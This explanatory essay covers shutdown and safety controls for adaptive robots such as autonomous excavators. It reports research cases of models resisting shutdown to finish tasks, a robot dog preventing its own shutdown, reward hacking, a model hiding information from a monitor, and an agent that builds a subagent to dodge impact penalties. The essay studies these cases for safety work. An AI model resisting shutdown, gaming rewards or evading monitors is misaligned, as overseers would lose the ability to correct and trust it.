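| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
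| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 trials. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. When Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning referred to completing the task and often included the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

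The evidence for this is good, though not quite as clear-cut as the table suggests. The instruction that brought compliance to 100% also told the model how to comply, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the clearer priority. Google DeepMind found that the clarified instructions from Schlatter's group worked less well than its own. A thousand trials without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, an excavator told to stop ten times a shift would fail to do so about once a month.

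Commenters on Google DeepMind's post disagreed about what it had ruled out. One argued that a model which resists shutdown to finish its task is already reasoning as instrumental convergence predicts, even if clear instructions can override it. A reply distinguished this narrow, task-dependent reasoning from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might instil. The experiments give little evidence of the general tendency. The narrow reasoning is enough to cause trouble in an excavator, because a planner with 60 centimetres left to dig could treat the key as an obstacle without valuing its own survival.

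The last row of the table also matches the trench example, in which the reason to stay on disappears once the job is done. This is some evidence that the models were trying to complete a task, so the choice of task and instructions matters more than any supposed instinct.

Thorstad considers the study by Schlatter and colleagues weak evidence of catastrophic risk because it tested one kind of task, with nothing harmful at stake, and because most of the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came from a single model. These criticisms are fair when the claim is about catastrophe, but they matter less on a building site, where a machine that ignores one stop command can kill someone. The named models all date from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to later ones.

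In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a robot dog controlled by a general language model acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

### One task, with and without a general planner

The argument's fourth premise fails for an excavator that runs only a small digging policy. If the excavator also has a general planner, much of the argument applies again, even if the machine still only digs trenches.

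| Premise | Small digging policy | With a general planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The work needs adaptation | Holds | Holds |
| 2. Training favours choice by long-run results | Holds for training by reward, with little reason to expect internal search | Holds, since comparing ways to finish a job is what a planner is for |
| 3. The learned objective may differ | Plausible, for objectives such as digging to a hard layer | Plausible, and harder to test |
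| 4. The objective reaches beyond the task | Fails, except that the digging may have no stopping point | Possible, depending on instructions and tools |
| 5. Staying on and gaining resources help | True, but the policy can't make use of it | Holds for staying on while the job is unfinished, and for resources the job can use |

The planner restores the fourth premise because it can represent that being shut down would leave the trench unfinished. This ability comes from its general training, not from learning to dig, so the planner's generality makes the argument serious more than the excavator's adaptation to the ground does.

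Restricting the planner's tools doesn't remove the problem entirely, since a planner limited to "dig", "move" and "stop" could still drive the excavator out of the manager's reach. It has no reason to do so if its instructions make stopping part of the job, but the experiments with language models suggest that the wording of those instructions can matter a great deal.

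## Limiting the goal through training

Clear instructions can stop a planner from treating the ignition key as an obstacle, and so can training that gives it no reason to. Researchers have proposed several such training methods, mostly for systems far more capable than an excavator.

Many of these proposals develop the idea of a task-directed AI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described in the mid-2010s. Such a system carries out a series of orders from people instead of pursuing one large goal indefinitely. Each order is limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. "Dig this trench" roughly fits this description, while "maximise tonnes moved" doesn't.

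A limited order isn't enough, since a system told to dig a trench might keep checking it forever. Yudkowsky therefore wanted such a system to also change little that the order doesn't mention, avoid searching too hard for the best result, and let people switch it off. Most of the proposals below try to achieve one of these properties.

### A time limit for each job

The simplest proposal limits how long a goal lasts. Engineers treat each job as a separate episode, and the reward counts only what happens before the job ends or a deadline passes. The software clears the machine's memory after each episode. Hoarding fuel for next week's trench earns no reward, so training doesn't encourage it.

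A discount factor also favours the near future, but less precisely than a hard cutoff, because the value of later rewards fades gradually. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, a hard cutoff can give nearby rewards a high value and later ones none. For example, an engineer could count only the rewards that arrive within a twenty-second scoop.

The time limit doesn't remove the robot's incentive to stay switched on while the trench is unfinished. A policy that gets no reward after the deadline also has no incentive to leave the trench walls stable or the spoil where the next crew can reach it. Engineers can include the final state of the site in the score, but they have to think of everything that matters.

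The reset may also be incomplete. A planner could leave notes in the site log and read them the next morning. If a server retrains a fleet overnight and scores it on monthly output, training can reward plans that last a month, even though each excavator's memory resets after every shift.

### Short-sighted training with human approval

Even within one job, a machine may learn a plan that scores well without doing the job properly. An excavator rewarded for each kilogram it lifts could dump soil at the edge of the trench, let it slide back in, and scoop it up again. Each scoop looks normal on its own, but the excavator is rewarded twice for moving the same soil. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce it because it reinforces early movements that lead to later rewards.

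Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes that credit. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Dumping soil at the edge now earns credit only if it looks like a good idea to the overseer, who doesn't have to notice the trick. It is enough that dumping there seems no better than dumping further away.

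Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The two methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in how they assigned credit.

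In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in the application hardly affected its score.

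The researchers wanted the ordinary model to learn to evade a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. They accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals than that monitoring causes them.

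The third setting is closest to a robot. An agent in a simple grid world earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then score twice. It didn't learn to do this when training optimized only one step ahead, but became more likely to as the horizon lengthened. With noise added to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, although some horizons still gave good performance without cheating.

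The benefit depends on approving each action without using its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made next, the hidden signals returned. Similarly, a foreman who rated each scoop after seeing the day's tonnage would restore the robot's incentive to move the same soil twice.

MONA also doesn't prevent a single action that is harmful but scores well, such as a violent scoop that overfills the bucket and cracks a pin. The steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge. On an excavator, a single joystick command is too short to assess and a whole trench is too long, so one scoop seems about right. Training would still have to reward each joystick command for its effects later in the same scoop.

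The drawback is that the machine won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and advise against using MONA on today's systems, for which they think monitoring is enough. The drawback should matter little in digging, since experienced operators understand most of what makes a good sequence of scoops. Engineers can even write the approval as a formula. Zhao and colleagues' formula for choosing the next digging spot works in much the same way, because it rates each spot by what the engineers think will help, without learning from how the digging turns out.

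### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisation to limit how hard a system searches for a high score. The system starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the scoops a skilled operator might make. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the operator, and as *q* approaches zero it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions the operator might take.

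If an act has probability *p* under ordinary behaviour, a quantiliser chooses it with probability at most *p*/*q*. At *q* = 0.01, it chooses a one-in-a-million act with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. A maximiser has no such limit, and will choose a disastrous act every time if an error in the score makes that act look best.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the same limit for costs. A system that samples from the top tenth has an expected cost at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, even when the cost includes harms left out of the score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses this limit to guarantee a minimum level of performance. If the score leaves out only harms, and these cost an average of *k* under ordinary behaviour, then a system that samples from the top fraction *q* has an average true performance of at least its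 average score minus *k*/*q*.

Here is an example with invented figures, in which the hidden harm from ordinary digging is worth 0.1 kg a scoop:

| Fraction *q* | Average load (kg) | Guaranteed value (kg) | Limit on a one-in-a-million act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 8.2 | −1.8 | 1 in 10,000 |

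The top half gives the best guarantee in the table. Being more selective adds little to the load but quickly increases the possible hidden harm.

The limit also applies to each decision separately, which is a problem for a machine that makes a thousand scoops a day. If the limit for a rare act is one in ten thousand per scoop, the act could happen once every ten days on average. The limit is even weaker for sequences. Suppose an accident requires three unusual scoops in a row, each of which an operator makes once in a hundred. The operator would make all three by chance once in a million attempts, but a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could make them every time, so the limit gives no protection. Choosing the whole sequence as one decision lowers the maximum probability to one in ten thousand, but it requires a distribution over whole sequences, which is harder to learn. MIRI acknowledges that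 ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was meant to keep moving but was scored on leaning forward, so an agent that maximised the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. In the hopping task, sampling from the top hundredth of human demonstrations also did substantially better than plain imitation, but in the other two tasks quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The method did best in a task where the guarantee didn't apply, so the theory was a poor predictor of which task would benefit.

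A related paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), studies an agent that sees false rewards in a few situations. The agent picks at random among all situations with a reading above a threshold. If one situation in a hundred is faulty, the recommended threshold is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. An excavator whose depth sensor reads too high in one spot would then usually end up somewhere with an accurate reading, provided there are enough other good spots, whereas an excavator that maximised its reading would go straight to the faulty spot.

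*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy distribution of behaviour would come from. Engineers can get one for digging fairly easily by recording good operators, but it is much harder to get one for a planner that faces situations no operator has dealt with. *Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to remain one when it modifies itself or builds another agent. MIRI had argued in 2015 that a quantiliser will avoid handing its work to a maximiser if doing so is bizarre by the standards of ordinary behaviour. This argument is convincing only if ordinary behaviour rarely includes delegating to other software, but modern site managers delegate to software every day.

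A co-author of a post by Forethought, a research organisation, says in a reply to a comment that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. Carey's approach was to imitate only the best demonstrations, which is easy for a small policy. Engineers with 104 recorded scoops could train on the best 52, but they couldn't sensibly use the best hundredth, which would be a single scoop.

### Penalties for side effects

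Another approach leaves the reward as it is and subtracts a penalty for changing other things. Listing everything that matters on a building site is hopeless, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, suggested measuring side effects indirectly. A machine that breaks a water pipe or blocks a road changes how well it could pursue many other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises such changes:

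*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Here *R* is the original reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each *Q*ᵢ is the reward the machine could expect for some other goal *i* if it took that action and then pursued *i* as well as possible. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

An excavator might have three other goals: reaching the gate, loading a truck and levelling ground. If it does nothing, it could collect 10, 8 and 2 for them, a total of 20. With λ at 0.67, two ways of digging compare as follows:

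| Action | Original reward | Ability at the other goals | Total change | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary scoop | 0.10 | 10, 7, 2 | 1 | 0.07 |
| A bigger scoop that cuts the site road | 0.20 | 4, 8, 0 | 8 | −0.07 |

The machine would choose the ordinary scoop, although nobody told it that the road mattered.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which matters when the machine is about to be switched off. A machine that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases its abilities compared with doing nothing. A penalty only on losses wouldn't cover that increase.

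Turner and colleagues compared versions of the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, stopping a pallet on its way to someone, and saving a vase and then putting it back where it would break. The full version passed all five tests, even though its other goals were random. In some settings, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. These results are encouraging for engineers who can't list everything worth protecting.

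But the full version had a perfect model of its small world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled its off switch. That version compared each action with only one step of doing nothing, and the machine would still have been on after that step. For a goal that earns 1 for every step spent switched on, and the discount factor used, 0.996, disabling the switch changed the measured ability by 1. Looking ahead to the shutdown would have given 250.

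The weight λ is also hard to set. In these tests, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its job, because reaching the target ended the episode and its chance to pursue anything else. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does useful work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the weight while the system runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Targeting a rate is sensible for minor damage such as scraped kerbs, but it is a poor way to protect people from injury because even a low rate permits some injuries.

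A more serious problem is that a capable agent can satisfy the formula and still cause harm. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes an agent that builds a second robot and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then do whatever the agent wants. Building the robot doesn't change the agent's own abilities, so it carries no penalty. The agent then does nothing, which never carries a penalty, while the second robot does the work without restriction. More generally, the formula measures what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions.

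One proposed fix is to measure the agent's ability at its own job instead of at other goals, since it can't easily hide a gain in that ability. This doesn't fully close the loophole, because the agent still isn't penalized for doing nothing. A digging policy can't build a robot, but a planner that can call in a second excavator from another company might do something similar without intending to evade anything.

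Digging poses its own problem because its purpose is to change the ground. A trench makes it harder to drive across the site, so it counts as a side effect by this measure, even though it is what the customer paid for. Engineers would have to choose the other goals so that the trench itself incurs a small penalty and a severed road incurs a large one. That brings back some of the listing that the method was meant to avoid.

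### No preference about when to stop

Another proposal starts from Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what happens when it stays on. Thornley (2024) argues in *The shutdown problem* that an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have a preference about whether it is shut down. If it is also patient enough to be useful, it will make sacrifices now to get what it prefers later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

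Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. An excavator trained this way would prefer digging ten metres of trench to digging eight if it ran until noon, and 25 metres to 20 if it ran until evening. It would have no preference between any outcome in which it ran until noon and any in which it ran until evening.

This lack of preference has to persist when one option improves slightly. If the excavator were indifferent between 10 metres by noon and 20 by evening, one extra metre by evening would make it prefer the evening option and give it a reason to keep running. The proposal therefore needs the excavator to have what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the options, meaning that a small improvement to one doesn't create a preference.

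Thorstad describes a 2026 attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train this. Their agents collected coins in grid worlds, where moving onto a certain square made the game last longer. The training reward was designed to stop an agent from settling on one game length. The researchers scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely, and on usefulness, the share of the available coins it collects given the length it gets. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

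Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a loss. Suppose an excavator can dig ten metres by noon, or 25 metres if it delays the stop until evening. An ordinary agent would delay the stop and dig 25 metres. A fully neutral agent would delay it half the time and average 17.5 metres, but still get a perfect score for usefulness, because it digs as much as possible in whatever time it has. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as more work is added to the longer option. The proportional loss is limited, though, because choosing evenly between two possible stopping times always gives at least half of what the better one would.

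The loss would matter less on a building site, where people set the working hours and nobody wants the excavator to extend them. But if running out of fuel counts as shutting down, a neutral machine has no reason to refuel, so engineers would have to define shutdown more narrowly or give the machine a separate rule about fuel.

The neutral agent delays the stop half the time, which is more worrying from a safety point of view. Thornley hopes that an agent without these preferences won't give up anything to change how long it runs, and that resisting people almost always requires giving something up. Random choices in a grid world don't test this very well. In a better test, the agent would have to give something up to delay the stop, and we would check that it no longer chooses to.

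Thornley doesn't think every agent needs such training. MuZero, a program that plays board games, presumably has no information that people can switch it off and couldn't stop them, so its preferences don't affect whether they can. The same is usually true of a small digging policy, so the proposal matters mainly for excavators with a planner.

### Removing unneeded skills

This problem arises because a planner can do much more than dig. Engineers could try to remove the skills it doesn't need instead of changing its goals. A planner that couldn't write messages or reason about people would have fewer ways to pursue any goal beyond digging the trench.

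In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found difficulties both with training a network on a narrow task from the start and with cutting a general network down to a narrow one.

Their test of training from the start used an artificial puzzle. A network received a string of zeros and ones and had to classify the number of ones in certain positions as odd or even. The harder versions combined the positions from several easier ones. Networks trained only on a hard version could fail to learn it in a reasonable time, while networks that also trained on the easy versions learned it much faster. Some narrow skills may therefore need broader training than the finished machine will ever use. Grütter and colleagues did something similar when training an excavator, starting with rocks placed right in front of the bucket in soft soil.

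Engineers can narrow a general network by pruning it, which means deleting the parts that contribute least to the wanted task and retraining what is left. Michaud and colleagues found that a single skill is often spread across many units, and that the same units often contribute to several skills. Pruning enough to remove an unwanted skill can therefore damage the wanted one, while pruning less can leave much of the unwanted skill in place.

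Adding a penalty during further training, to push the wanted skill into fewer parts of the network before pruning, had some success. Pruning could also work better than distillation, in which engineers train a small network from scratch to copy a large one's answers. Engineers can therefore get a smaller, more specialised network, but they have no guarantee that all its other skills are gone. A skill that no longer appears in tests may return after a little retraining, which could easily happen if a fleet of robots updates its weights every night.

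For the planner in an excavator, the wanted and unwanted skills also depend on some of the same knowledge. The planner needs some knowledge of people to follow the instruction "stop if anyone comes near the trench". Without it, the planner would be less able to manipulate the site manager, but also less able to understand why the manager wants it to stop.

### What each limit costs a digger

| Proposal | Main cost in useful work | What it assumes about the machine |
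|---|---|---|
| A time limit for each job | Neglect of anything after the deadline | Only that training uses a reward |
| Short-sighted training with approval | Good plans that the overseer can't recognise | It may find plans that people don't understand |
| Quantilisation | Results better than good ordinary work | It can exploit errors in its score |
| Side-effect penalties | Slow or unfinished jobs if the penalty is too high | It can estimate its future abilities |
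| No preference about when to stop | Work lost by stopping early | It can influence its own shutdown |
| Skill removal | Some loss of the wanted skill, plus retraining | It starts as a large general model |

For an excavator that runs only a small digging policy, the time limit and a mild form of quantilisation require almost no extra work, because engineers already train in short episodes and can easily discard the worst recordings. Having a human approve each scoop would take more effort, but a formula for choosing the next spot to dig serves much of the same purpose. The other three proposals would add complexity to guard against abilities that the policy doesn't have.

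Approval is the most promising method for a general planner, because there are far fewer plans than scoops to review, so a manager can read each plan and reject one that closes the road. Training the planner on these judgements, rather than on metres dug, would also avoid rewarding it for tricks that the manager missed. Thornley's proposal more directly addresses the planner's incentive to keep going, but the evidence for it so far comes from agents collecting coins, which is not enough to justify relying on it to stop a twelve-tonne machine.

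## Limiting the machine from outside

Training can fail without anyone noticing, so engineers also want limits that hold whatever the policy has learned. If a policy has learned to dig down to the hard layer instead of to two metres, a separate program that blocks the bucket at two metres will stop it, even if its author knew nothing about the policy's training. Other limits work earlier, by keeping any one part of the system from controlling the whole job.

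### Dividing the work among services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI can provide very broad capabilities without one broad agent. In Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform certain tasks, which can include developing new services. Agents are then one product among others, and progress in AI doesn't depend on them.

Drexler argues that engineers can limit what a system can do by restricting the information and resources that cross its boundaries. On a building site, one service might survey the ground, another plan the order of work, another dig, and another measure the finished trench. The surveying service would have no control over the bucket, and the digging service would have no information about what the trench was for. The digging service could also accept only a start point, an end point and a depth, and reject any depth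 greater than two metres, whatever the planning service's reason for requesting it.

Drexler also holds that a system with a bounded task can still know a great deal about the world. This would help with the planner that has to understand people to keep away from them. Engineers could restrict what the planner may do with its knowledge without reducing that knowledge.

One objection is that services may act as one agent once engineers connect them. If a planner can call for digging, order fuel and message the site manager, the five programs involved will look to the manager like a single system trying to finish the trench.

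Drexler replies that a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any single measure of value. An old puzzle about voting illustrates this. Suppose three services choose a route across the site by majority vote, and each ranks the routes consistently:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving fuel | A | B | C |
| Saving time | B | C | A |
| Protecting the ground | C | A | B |

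Two of the three members prefer route A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single ranking of the routes is consistent with these choices, so the group isn't a maximiser even though each member could be.

This shows that composed services needn't amount to one agent, but they still might. In the robot systems that companies now sell, a planner holds the whole instruction and directs the other parts, so the planner's ranking, rather than a vote among services, determines what the system does. Drexler accepts that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study, but also claims that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. That is easier to believe of services with different training and no private channel between them than of several copies of one model that can message each other freely.

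Another proposal would limit the properties of the whole system. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre wants governments to prevent the development of systems that have all three at or above top human level. Companies would instead build "Tool AI", which may be very capable but does not fully combine the three. Developers of systems that did combine them would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, while more limited systems would be exempt.

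An excavator with a small digging policy is far below this line. One with a general planner is still below it, because today's planners make too many mistakes, but a manufacturer can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by keeping one of the three properties low. Autonomy is probably the easiest to reduce, by having a manager approve each day's plan. Making the planner less general is harder, because engineers can't yet remove skills cleanly.

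Aguirre allows people to combine tools into larger systems as long as humans oversee the result, so the objection about composed services applies here too. Oversight limits the system's autonomy only if people review its plans before approving them. A manager who approves forty plans in a row without reading them is letting the system act autonomously.

### Frozen weights and reviewed updates

Freezing the weights during a shift ensures that the robot digs with the policy the engineers tested. How much this helps depends on how well they test each update before installing it, and thorough testing takes a discouragingly large number of trials.

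Suppose a new set of weights makes the excavator swing its bucket too far once in every 10,000 scoops. A fleet of fifty machines, each making a thousand scoops a day, would do this about five times a day. To be 95% confident that the fault is rarer than one in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 test scoops without a failure. At twenty seconds a scoop, one machine would have to dig continuously for about a week.

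Engineers can't do this every night. They can run the tests in simulation, which is much faster but less reliable. They can also update the fleet once a month instead of once a day, or install the new weights on two machines first and watch them. These measures help, but none rules out a rare fault. A learned policy may still fail in a way that no test caught, and something else then has to stop the bucket from reaching a person.

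### A defined operating area

The simplest protection is to define where the machine may go and stop it at the boundary. Engineers can enter the boundary in the machine's software as a list of coordinates, or put up a fence with a switch that cuts the machine's power when someone opens the gate.

The area limit has to apply to the whole machine, because an excavator whose tracks stay two metres inside the fence can still swing an eight-metre arm over the footpath outside. The area also needs a floor and a ceiling. A floor two metres down protects whatever is buried below the trench, and a ceiling keeps the boom away from overhead power lines.

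A software boundary is only as accurate as the machine's estimate of its position. If the satellite receiver is off by half a metre, the boundary is too. The usual remedy is to set the boundary further in, which reduces the working area. A harder problem is that the effects of the work can leave the area even if the machine doesn't. An excavator that cuts a water main at a permitted spot and depth can flood the neighbouring street. The boundary would have prevented this only if someone had known about the main and excluded it from the permitted area.

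### A simple controller that takes over

A network with 77,000 weights is a poor choice for enforcing a boundary, because engineers can't check everything it might do. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design called Simplex for this kind of problem. A complicated controller normally runs the machine. A much simpler controller does the work badly, or just stops the machine, but engineers can prove that it is safe. A monitor watches the machine and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

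The design depends on the timing of the handover. Suppose the simple controller only brakes, takes half a second to respond, and then slows the machine by 1 metre per second every second.

| Speed towards the fence | Travel before the brakes respond | Travel while braking | Latest point for the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.13 m | 0.38 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |

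Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 metres per second triples the distance the machine needs to stop. A monitor that always triggered a stop one metre from the fence would be adequate at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the machine would end up two metres beyond the fence.

The proof covers only the monitor and the simple controller, so it still holds if engineers replace the learned policy or let it keep training during use. The policy's actions are unrestricted as long as the simple controller can still bring the machine to safety. This suits adaptive robots well, because nobody has to verify the part that adapts.

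The proof depends on the physics. If wet clay halves the braking, the machine needs five metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and a monitor that hands over control at three metres will be too late. Engineers therefore have to assume the worst ground the machine may meet, which makes it stop earlier than necessary on better ground. The braking itself must also be safe. An excavator that halts abruptly on a slope with a boulder in its raised bucket may tip over, so its simple controller may have to lower the load as well as stop the tracks.

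Since 2014 the US Air Force has applied the same principle to F-16 fighters, fitting them with software that predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the software takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Here the complicated controller is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness. The software waits until almost the last moment, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Site staff would do the same to an excavator's monitor. The excavator's monitor has an easier job in one respect, because it can usually stop the machine where it is, which is impossible for an aircraft in flight.

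### Slowing down near a limit

Simplex does nothing until the handover and then takes over completely. A control barrier function limits the machine more gradually. Write *h* for the distance to the fence. The rule is that *h* may shrink only at a rate proportional to itself:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

If α is 0.5 per second, the machine's speed towards the fence can be at most 0.5 times its distance in metres.

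| Distance to the fence | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.05 m/s |

A machine that always moved at the highest permitted speed would take just under three seconds to go from four metres from the fence to one metre, and more than four seconds to go from one metre to ten centimetres. It would keep slowing down and never reach the fence.

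A small program called a safety filter applies the rule. It receives each command from the policy, passes it on unchanged if it satisfies the rule, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. If the policy commands a speed of 1.5 metres per second towards the fence, the filter allows it at a distance of four metres but reduces it to 0.5 at one metre. The filter does not affect movement along the fence or away from it, so the machine can work right beside the boundary.

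The barrier uses the same formula as the depth rule, but to set the bucket's maximum speed rather than its actual speed. If the barrier is set at two metres and the policy is aiming for a hard layer at four, the bucket slows as it approaches two metres and goes no deeper. The policy still aims for the hard layer, and may push against the limit for hours.

A function counts as a control barrier function only if the machine always has some command available that satisfies the rule. Limited braking can make this impossible. A machine that follows the rule exactly must decelerate at 0.5 times its speed, so at 2 metres per second it must slow by 1 metre per second every second. If wet clay allows only half that braking, the machine can't meet the rule at that speed. Engineers can fix this by capping the speed at 1 metre per second. They also have to allow for measurement error, because if the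 sensor overestimates the distance to the fence by 30 centimetres, the machine will settle 30 centimetres past it.

The filter can affect what the policy learns. If engineers train a new policy on recordings made with the filter on, reckless commands near the fence will have no bad results in those recordings, and the policy may come to depend on the filter to slow the robot down. That is harmless until a technician switches the filter off for maintenance. Logging every command the filter changes would reveal the problem, because the number of changed commands would rise from one update to the next. Such a rise would also be an early sign that a policy was pursuing a goal other than its job.

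### Standards and tests for work near people

Unlike a fence, a person can walk towards an excavator. The distance between them then shrinks even if the machine is stationary, and no rule about the machine's own speed can prevent that. So the machine has to stop early enough to allow for the person's movement as well as its own.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, includes rules for robots that share a space with people, which were previously in a separate document. One method, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stay far enough from a person to allow for the distance each could move before the robot stops, plus sensor error. Suppose a warehouse arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then slows steadily to a stop over 0.4 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in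 that half-second. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it reacts and 0.2 metres while stopping. The required distance is therefore 1.1 metres, plus an allowance for sensor error.

The standard applies to industrial robots such as warehouse arms, so an excavator needs its own rules, but the same calculation applies. The calculation assumes that the sensors detect the person, and for a general-purpose robot, detection increasingly depends on a learned model.

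Google DeepMind tested such a model, the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2, in 2026. Hansen and Xu report that it halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work by itself only once the area was clear. The planner also did better than its predecessor and other leading models on two sets of safety tests, one for following stated physical constraints and one for detecting people nearby. Google DeepMind has introduced a further test of whether planners that direct an action model enforce safety constraints, keep watching their surroundings, judge whether a task is physically possible, and ask a person when an instruction is unclear.

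These are sensible tests, though the humanoid result comes from the developer's own trials. But a planner that stops for people relies on a learned skill, which may fail in fog or when someone is crouching behind a pile of soil, so it can't replace a separate system outside the model. Google DeepMind seems to agree, since its model card rules out safety-critical uses of ER 2.

A learned detector can still add protection. Suppose the planner overlooks one person in a hundred and a separate laser scanner overlooks one in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both overlook the same person only once in 100,000 cases. On a dusty site, their errors are probably related because dust hides people from the camera and the laser at the same time, so the real rate could be much closer to one in a thousand.

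### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, makes several of these engineering ideas legal duties. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Annex III lists the safety requirements, and its section 1.2.1 covers control systems.

Section 1.2.1 has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. In the consolidated text of May 2026, there are three:

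- The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- The machine must be able to record data about safety-related decisions made by its software, and the data must be kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

Other rules in the section apply to every machine. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A log must record each version of the safety software for five years after it is uploaded. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command.

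An excavator that works with nobody in the cab also has to meet the rules for autonomous mobile machinery. It must work inside an enclosed zone with protection around the edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Where relevant, it needs a function that lets a human supervisor monitor it remotely. The only commands this function may allow are to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position. If the function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

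This last rule matters for the argument about shutdown, although it was presumably meant for radio failures. A planner with an unfinished trench might have a reason to cut the connection through which the supervisor can stop it. On a machine that obeys the rule, cutting the connection also stops the digging, so it would not help the planner finish the trench. The Regulation requires something similar for remote-controlled machines, which have to stop if they receive no validation signal within a set time. With a limit of half a second, a machine moving at 2 metres per second would travel a metre after the last signal before it began to brake.

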